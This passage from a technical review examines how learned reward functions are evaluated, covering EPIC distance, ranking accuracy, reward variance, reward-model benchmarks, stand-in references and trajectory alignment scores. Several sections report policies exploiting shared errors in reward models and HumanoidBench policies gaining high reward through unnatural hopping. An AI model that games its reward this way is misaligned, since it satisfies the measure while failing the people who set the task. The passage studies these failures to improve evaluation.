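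Shaping also affected safety during training. The potential must be zero when a run ends, and stepping into lava ends the run. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal therefore gets about +0.5 for stepping into lava, but at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. Lava is never the best choice over a whole run, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53 per cent of runs under the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23 per cent under the plain reward.

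The results come from two small tasks with one set of training settings, so the sizes of the effects may differ with other tasks or settings. But they show that a distance of zero does not predict equal performance after a fixed amount of training.

### Accuracy as a comparison with reference preferences

Rewards for language models usually give one number to a complete answer. Their benchmarks tend to supply reference preferences instead of a reference reward, and report accuracy, the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. If the reference ranks three answers A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, two of the three pairs are in the right order and the accuracy is 67 per cent.

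Accuracy, like EPIC, is a direct comparison, because it can be computed without training a policy. It ignores scale and any constant added to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt, which is what potential shaping amounts to in a single-step task. It also ignores differences that affect the EPIC distance. For example, if the reference reward gives three answers 1, 0.9 and 0, and the learned reward gives them 1, 0.1 and 0, the accuracy is 100 per cent but the Pearson distance is 0.42.

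The choice of answers has the same role as the coverage distribution. *RewardBench 2* uses 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct and three incorrect answers, so a random reward scores 25 per cent. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers, so they may differ from those of the model to be trained.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward can train slowly

Accuracy depends on the order of the answers, but training also depends on the gaps between their rewards. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards for the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers.

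The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number for each possible answer, where a higher number makes the answer more likely. Standard training, known as policy gradient, changes the number for answer y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer. Answers with above-average reward become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If all the answers the policy is likely to give have almost the same reward, the second factor is close to zero for each of them and the policy barely changes, even if the reward ranks them correctly.

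Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. The time the average reward takes to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds whether the rise is measured in the learned reward or the reference reward.

They also showed that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The slow reward is nearly equal for all the answers the policy is likely to produce, while the fast one is high for a single good answer and ranks almost everything else wrongly. The proof assumes the simple policy above and exact gradients, and it shows only that such rewards exist.

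In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on six rewards, with a larger reward model as the reference. Five were learned from different mixtures of training data. The sixth was the copy of the reference described earlier, which ranks answers identically but with smaller gaps between scores. The table shows how well each property of a reward correlated with the rise in the reference reward after one pass through the training prompts.

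| Property of the learned reward | Correlation with the rise |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations make accuracy look worse than it is. Ranking the five ordinary rewards by accuracy on the policy's own answers gives the same order as ranking them by variance. The two rankings differ only because of the sixth reward, which the team built to have the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. The experiment proves that accuracy can mislead, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with rewards that people actually train.

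Variance alone can also mislead. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, the reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own reward. It was also inaccurate, so the reference reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model, as measured by the reference reward, varied with the language model being trained.

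### Benchmark scores and training results

*RewardBench 2* examines two uses of reward models. In one, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests. Accuracy should matter most in this use, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it.

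Performance after training was much harder to predict. *RewardBench 2* used PPO to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on each of 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. These policies matched a version of the same model trained directly on preferences, which averages 60.3 on nine tests, up from 54.1 before training. Reporting the best checkpoint from a range of settings may have helped to even out the results, since it can hide a reward model's failures.

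Some high-scoring reward models then did badly. Performance fell when the team had built the reward model from a different base model than the policy, or had trained it on a different mix of prompts. Either low variance or low accuracy on this policy's answers could explain the drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The team advises applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

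Accuracy can also fail to predict a policy's performance for reasons unrelated to the speed of training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions. Since its training reward still rose, the problem was what RRM-32B rewarded. Benchmarks that better covered the answers a policy moves towards during training might have revealed the problem beforehand.

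*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case that fits the variance explanation better. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. One judge with 8 billion parameters did well on a fixed set of answers, but late in training its rewards were nearly constant within every group the researchers examined. The rewards from a judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied more, and training on them produced the strongest policy. The researchers examined only eight groups of four answers for each judge, all at the same point in training, so the pattern might differ earlier.

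### Errors that speed up training

The objection also applies to rewards that are not equivalent to the reference. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward with mistakes can train a better policy than the reference does in the same time. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 30 per cent of the time, and a bad one otherwise. The reference assigns these answers rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is −0.44. Under policy gradient, the excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre answer's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37. The policy therefore moves quickly towards the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time.

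Now suppose a learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, and only the excellent answer is above it, so only that answer's number rises. With the three answers weighted equally, this reward has a Pearson distance of 0.46 from the reference. Yet both rewards have the same best answer, so optimising the learned reward perfectly would lose no return, and training on it is faster than training on the reference.

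The effect also appears in language models. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding the model only when it satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

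Shang and colleagues criticise EPIC, DARD, STARC and accuracy for counting departures from the reference without regard to how a policy learns. They adjusted accuracy to ignore a wrong ranking when the answers it wrongly favours still score below the policy's average, because training will usually make those answers less likely anyway. In tests on 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was still unreliable. Its correlation with the rise in the reference reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

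### Measuring ease of training separately

Someone defending distances can accept all this evidence and reply that ease of training is a separate property, because a distance compares the behaviour two rewards incentivise, not how quickly a given learner can learn it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this position in their work on learning rewards without sampling the environment. Their stated objective is to maximise agreement between how the learned and true rewards rank trajectories, and they treat whether a reward can train a policy as a different problem.

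There are good reasons to assess a reward's ease of training separately from its correctness. Ease of training depends on the learner, as the results with several language models showed, so no single number could describe it for a reward that many people will use. It can also change while the best policies stay the same. If a reward is correct but slow to train on, an engineer can add a potential, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar did. Because a potential leaves the best policies unchanged, it can't fix a reward that favors the wrong ones.

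This reply gives up part of Gleave and colleagues' claim that a low distance predicts a high return. It supports using a distance to find rewards with the wrong content, but not to choose the reward that will produce the best policy after a million steps of PPO. It is also less reassuring in large problems, where nobody trains a policy to the optimum, so the path training takes always affects the result.

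Measuring ease of training often takes little compute. For a language model, one can sample several answers to each prompt before training, score them, and compute the reward variance, or count the prompts on which all the answers get nearly the same reward. One has to repeat the measurement as the policy changes. For a robot or a game, no shortcut is established, and the practical method is to train briefly with several seeds and compare the learning curves with those of a control policy trained on the reference reward.

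The comparison with the reference can continue during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a language model on questions with known answers and checks the reward against the answer key on all 25,600 answers in each run. The researchers had calibrated the reward on answers from four other models and then frozen it. Its probabilities followed the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as those of a standard judge, and the gap did not widen as the policy changed. The reward's greater accuracy only partly led to a better policy, because on some groups of answers both rewards gave almost no usable signal. The researchers could identify this cause because they measured accuracy and signal separately.

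Which measure to use depends on what the reward is for:

| Purpose | Main measure | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Training one policy with a known algorithm in a known environment | Trial training runs, scored by the reference | Reward variance, to discard rewards that give the policy nothing to learn from |
| Choosing among sampled answers without training | Accuracy on answers from the same model | Accuracy by subject, since a reward can be good at one and poor at another |
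| Reusing a reward in new environments or with other algorithms | Distance on several coverage distributions | New policies trained from scratch |
| Comparing methods of learning rewards | Distance and return, reported separately | A control trained on the reference |

When a distance is the main measure, the evidence so far supports only coarse decisions. A tester could reasonably choose a reward at a distance of 0.05 over one at 0.6, provided that the transitions used to compute the distance cover the states a new policy will visit. The distance gives little reason to choose between rewards at 0.2 and 0.3, and the tester would learn more by looking at the transitions where each disagrees with the reference.

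## Where the reference reward comes from

Every distance described so far needs a reference reward, but people usually learn a reward because they can't write down the true one. With the true reward, they could usually train a policy directly. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues recommend distances mainly for data sets that already contain true rewards.

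Sometimes the true reward is available but takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. In other cases, a designer has modified an existing reward to make it easier to train on and wants to check that the new version still rewards the same behaviour. Most users of reward learning are in neither position and need a substitute for the true reward.

### Known rewards in benchmarks

Benchmark designers choose tasks whose reward they know and hide that reward from the learner. The distance between the learned reward and the hidden one then measures how well the learning method recovers a reward. A user has to assume that the method will do about as well on a task whose reward nobody knows.

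*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, introduced RewardPrediction, a benchmark for agents that act through text. It has 2,454 trajectories from five environments: household tasks, school science experiments, text adventures, online shopping and stacking blocks. The model under test reads a goal, such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet, and the actions and observations so far. After each step, it estimates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the goal. Its score is the average distance between these estimates and the reference rewards.

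The benchmark uses a simplified EPIC. For rewards that depend only on the state reached, EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the two lists of rewards, as in the earlier example with states A, B and C. Shen and colleagues took this simplification from *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The simplified version needs no invented transitions, but it doesn't remove shaping, so a model whose estimates contained shaping would get a worse score.

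Computing the correlation within each trajectory also ignores differences in scale between trajectories. A model's output could rise from 0 to 1 in one successful run and from 0 to 0.01 in another, and both would count as perfect. In a failed run, the reference is 0 at every step and the correlation is undefined, so failures need a separate scoring rule.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| VLWM-critic, an existing learned reward | 0.738 |
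| Naive monotonic baseline | 0.540 |
| Reward model trained on one environment | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| Language model asked to judge progress, best version | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Reward model trained on all five environments | 0.282 |

StateFactory, the team's own method, uses a language model to turn each observation into a list of objects and their properties. The reward is the similarity between this list and one describing the goal. StateFactory needs no training on the benchmark, yet it performs nearly as well as the reward model trained on all five environments. Reward models trained on a single environment transferred badly. Their distance to the reference reward averaged 0.29 in the environment they were trained on and 0.60 in the other four.

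Even this "ground truth" is partly an assumption. When an expert's run takes T steps, the reference after step t is t/T, as if every step made equal progress. Suppose an expert takes ten steps to put a mug away and spends the first five looking for it. A model that gives 0 during the search and 1 afterwards has a correlation of 0.87 with the reference, and therefore a distance of 0.25, although its view of the progress is arguably just as reasonable. The three best methods in the table have distances between 0.28 and 0.32, so some of their apparent error, and perhaps their order, could come from this convention. (Shen and colleagues add random steps at the start and end of expert runs, so a model can't score well just by raising its estimate over time.)

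When an agent used StateFactory's rewards to choose among possible actions, its success rate on the household tasks rose from 34 to 56 per cent. But the comparison was with an agent that had no such reward, so it doesn't show that a reward with a distance of 0.297 is better for planning than one with a distance of 0.322.

### A stand-in trained on more data

Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could train a reward on a large human data set and use it as the reference for methods that learn from less data. Several of the language-model experiments described earlier similarly used a larger reward model or a separate judge as the reference.

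The stand-in has errors of its own, but the triangle inequality limits how much they matter:

distance to the truth ≤ distance to the stand-in + the stand-in's own distance to the truth

Suppose the stand-in is 0.20 from the true reward, and learned rewards A and B are 0.10 and 0.25 from the stand-in. A is then between 0.10 and 0.30 from the true reward, and B is between 0.05 and 0.45, so B could be the better reward. The tester could be certain that A is closer to the true reward only if the distances from A and B to the stand-in differed by more than 0.40, twice the stand-in's own distance from the true reward. For a gap as small as the 0.025 between StateFactory and the language-model judge, the stand-in would have to be within 0.0125 of the true reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9997.

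These are worst cases. If A's differences from the stand-in are unrelated to the stand-in's own errors, A's correlation with the true reward is the product of the two correlations. Distances of 0.10 and 0.20 correspond to correlations of 0.98 and 0.92, so A's correlation with the true reward is about 0.90 and its distance from the true reward is 0.22. That distance is larger if the two sets of errors reinforce each other and smaller if they partly cancel.

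It is harder to establish that the stand-in is 0.20 from the true reward. If the true reward can be evaluated, but only with a lot of resources, the tester can evaluate it on a sample of transitions not used to train the stand-in and measure the distance there. But if the true reward exists only as what people want, nobody can look up its value for a transition. The tester can check how well the stand-in predicts new human choices. This is useful, but it doesn't give an EPIC distance, because a reward can rank every pair correctly and still be far from the reference.

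Another idea is to train two stand-ins for the true reward on separate halves of the data and measure the distance between them. This can reveal errors but can't rule them out. If the two are 0.20 apart, at least one must be 0.10 or more from the true reward. But stand-ins only 0.02 apart could both be 0.30 from it if they err in the same direction.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a likely case of such shared error. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained two reward models on separate sets of preferences, used one to train a language model, and used the other to measure the result. Both reward models started from base models trained on the same text, which limits how much their mistakes could differ. The second reward model may therefore have missed some of the ways the language model exploited the first.

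The triangle inequality also holds only if the tester measures all three distances on the same transitions. *Helping or Herding?* reports that reward models that agree on answers like those in their training data often disagree on the answers a language model gives after further training, so a stand-in's error on the old answers may be a poor guide to its error on the new ones.

### Comparing learned rewards with each other

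Without a reference reward, a tester can still measure the distances between learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues propose clustering rewards learned with different methods or data, and suggest that larger clusters "are more likely to be correct" because several methods reached a similar result.

This would have worked in PointMaze. On transitions from a random policy, the rewards learned from labels and from preferences were 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, so they were at most 0.105 apart. The two AIRL rewards were at least 0.50 from both of these and at least 0.20 from each other. A tester who had never seen the true reward would have found one close pair, and those two rewards were the closest to the true one.

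Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two methods finds the right reward 70 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of ten equally likely mistakes. If the methods fail independently, then when they agree, they are right 98 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, and make the same mistake in 87 per cent of those failures, then when they agree, they are right only 73 per cent of the time, which is barely better than one method alone.

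*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

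Legal questions are only an analogy, but reward models behave similarly. *Helping or Herding?* found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, especially when their members had different pretraining, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that exposing an error every judge endorses takes evidence from outside the panel. Choosing judges from different companies, or with different designs, does not guarantee that they fail independently.

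How much evidence a cluster provides therefore depends on what its members have in common. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, averaging five networks prevented the failures that single networks caused, probably because the networks made different mistakes about the outside room. Adding more networks would not have helped with a fault in the data. If every annotator watched a robot through a camera that hid whether the robot was holding the object, every method trained on their choices could learn the same wrong reward. The size of a cluster also depends on which methods the tester includes. Ten AIRL rewards trained with slightly different settings might well have formed the largest cluster in PointMaze.

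Disagreement between two rewards is stronger evidence than agreement. If they are 0.60 apart, at least one of them is 0.30 or more from the true reward, whatever they have in common. The tester can then show people the transitions on which the two disagree most. Gleave and colleagues also suggest examining one member of a cluster in detail and using the regret bound to apply the findings to its neighbours, but the bound is so loose that this would work only for very close neighbours.

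### Human rankings in place of a reward

People can often judge behaviour even when they can't write down a reward for it. For simulated humanoid tasks with no true reward, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* had people label whether the robot had reached the goal, and measured rewards by their EPIC distance from those yes-or-no labels. Such labels suit tasks with a clear goal state, and for other tasks people can rank whole runs.

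Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such rankings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with their ranking by return under a candidate reward, using a Kendall rank correlation:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree, which is pairwise accuracy on a different scale.

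In the paper's example, a car can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. The person can also rank uncertain outcomes, such as a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The expected return of this gamble is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five of the six pairs of these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

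Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1, because the order of three outcomes doesn't show how much worse a crash is than staying parked. Preferring to stay parked implies that the penalty for a crash should be more than 90. Questions about gambles therefore provide some of the information that a plain ranking omits.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential shaping doesn't change it in endless runs either, if the two sides of each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some potential can reverse the order, as Muslimani and colleagues prove. ERC has the same weakness.

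The choice of trajectories matters here, just as the choice of coverage distribution matters for EPIC. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, and took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test environment, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with coefficients from 1,200, so a person may not have to rank many.

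That environment was Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent should be hungry for as few steps as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning looked at a ranking of 12 runs and then repeatedly chose between two rewards. Each person did this with three different amounts of information. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reward trained better policies than the other, averaged over three learning algorithms.

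| Information shown | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The coefficient clearly helped people find rewards that train good policies, at least in a small world. But the participants believed that an expert on the task had ranked the runs, when the researchers had computed the ranking from the number of steps without hunger. The study shows that a correct ranking of 12 runs can identify the better reward, but it does not show how much a real expert's mistakes would matter.

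A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026), used real judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Eleven practitioners then set the eight weights of a reward by hand. After every change, five saw only the return of each clip, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20 per cent of runs for the first group and 63 per cent for the second. The standard errors are about 20 percentage points each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

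Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average, so the team looked for a way to learn them. The coefficient jumps whenever two trajectories swap places in the ranking, so it has no useful gradient for a learning algorithm. The team's version, Soft-TAC, replaces each pair's score of +1 or −1 with a smooth curve, tanh(α × difference in return), where α sets how sharply the score changes, and averages over the pairs. The curve is almost flat for pairs whose returns differ greatly in the opposite direction from the label, so those pairs hardly affect training, whereas the usual loss for learning from preferences gives them the most weight. This protects against mistaken labels, but it could make the learner ignore a correct label that the reward strongly contradicts.

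| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Usual loss | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the improvement in Gran Turismo 7, a racing game, was statistically significant, and the preferences there came from lap times instead of people. In Hopper, policies trained on rewards learned from people's ratings earned only 40 per cent of the return that the task's own reward produced. The return doesn't show whether the learned rewards were inaccurate or the people wanted something different from what the task's reward measures. A reward trained with Soft-TAC also needs to be evaluated on new rankings, because a high coefficient on the training pairs shows only that the reward fits those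 pairs.

Other researchers use the coefficient to avoid training policies. Training a top agent in Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many rewards, and trained agents only on those that agreed best with preferences from earlier rounds. The filter can't help in the first round, when there are no preferences yet. The preferences also came from a vision-language model, so the filter won't catch mistakes that model makes consistently.

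In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went further and used the coefficient instead of training policies in their work on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. They did this partly to save computing time and partly because the coefficient covers bad and mediocre behaviour as well as the best. On an insulin reward that puts health risks first, their method scored 0.85 when given a realistic written description of the aims, while a language model that wrote a reward directly from the same description scored 0.27.

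The ranking came from a known true reward, so this is another benchmark result. All 500 trajectories came from policies at successive stages of training on that reward, and this training did not favour exploiting the learned reward's errors. A learned reward could rank all 500 correctly and still overvalue some behaviour that none of them contains.

### When the reference is wrong

Benchmark rewards can be wrong too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found serious faults in HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. The reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, a forward speed close to one metre per second and low effort, but does not cover how the legs should move. Of 67 learned policies, 9 achieved more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops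 backwards-facing and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the fault lies in the reference reward rather than in training.

The only two raters were both members of the research team, but the judgement did not depend on fine distinctions. Of 73 ratings of naturalness on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

A learned reward identical to this reference would have a distance of zero and give just as much reward for hopping backwards. A learned reward that required a normal walk would be further from the reference, so an improvement would be measured as an error. This follows from the definition of the distance; the team did not observe it, because they measured EPIC distances only on other tasks.

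Human judgement is not always a better reference. People's ratings of task completion had a correlation with the benchmark's score of 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on Assistax's simulated care tasks, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. On HumanoidBench, the low correlation reflects a faulty reward. On Assistax, the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, and they gave higher scores than the benchmark did. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the ratings or the reward are wrong.

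For the highest-scoring policies, replacing human raters with a vision-language model increased the difference between the ratings and the benchmark's score from about 0.23 to about 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Where people can see what matters, a benchmark designer can check a reference against their rankings. If a learned reward ranks a pair of runs differently from people, either it ranks the pair differently from the reference or the reference ranks the pair differently from people. So, ignoring ties, the share of pairs on which the learned reward differs from people is at most the sum of the other two shares. For example, if the reference differs from people on 10 per cent of pairs, and a learned reward differs from the reference on 5 per cent, the learned reward differs from people on at most 15 per cent. The designer can measure that 10 per cent, unlike the stand-in's EPIC error,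 by asking people once about a few hundred pairs and testing every learned reward on the same pairs. The pairs should include runs designed to exploit flaws in the reference, such as a robot hopping backwards, or the measured share may be misleadingly low.
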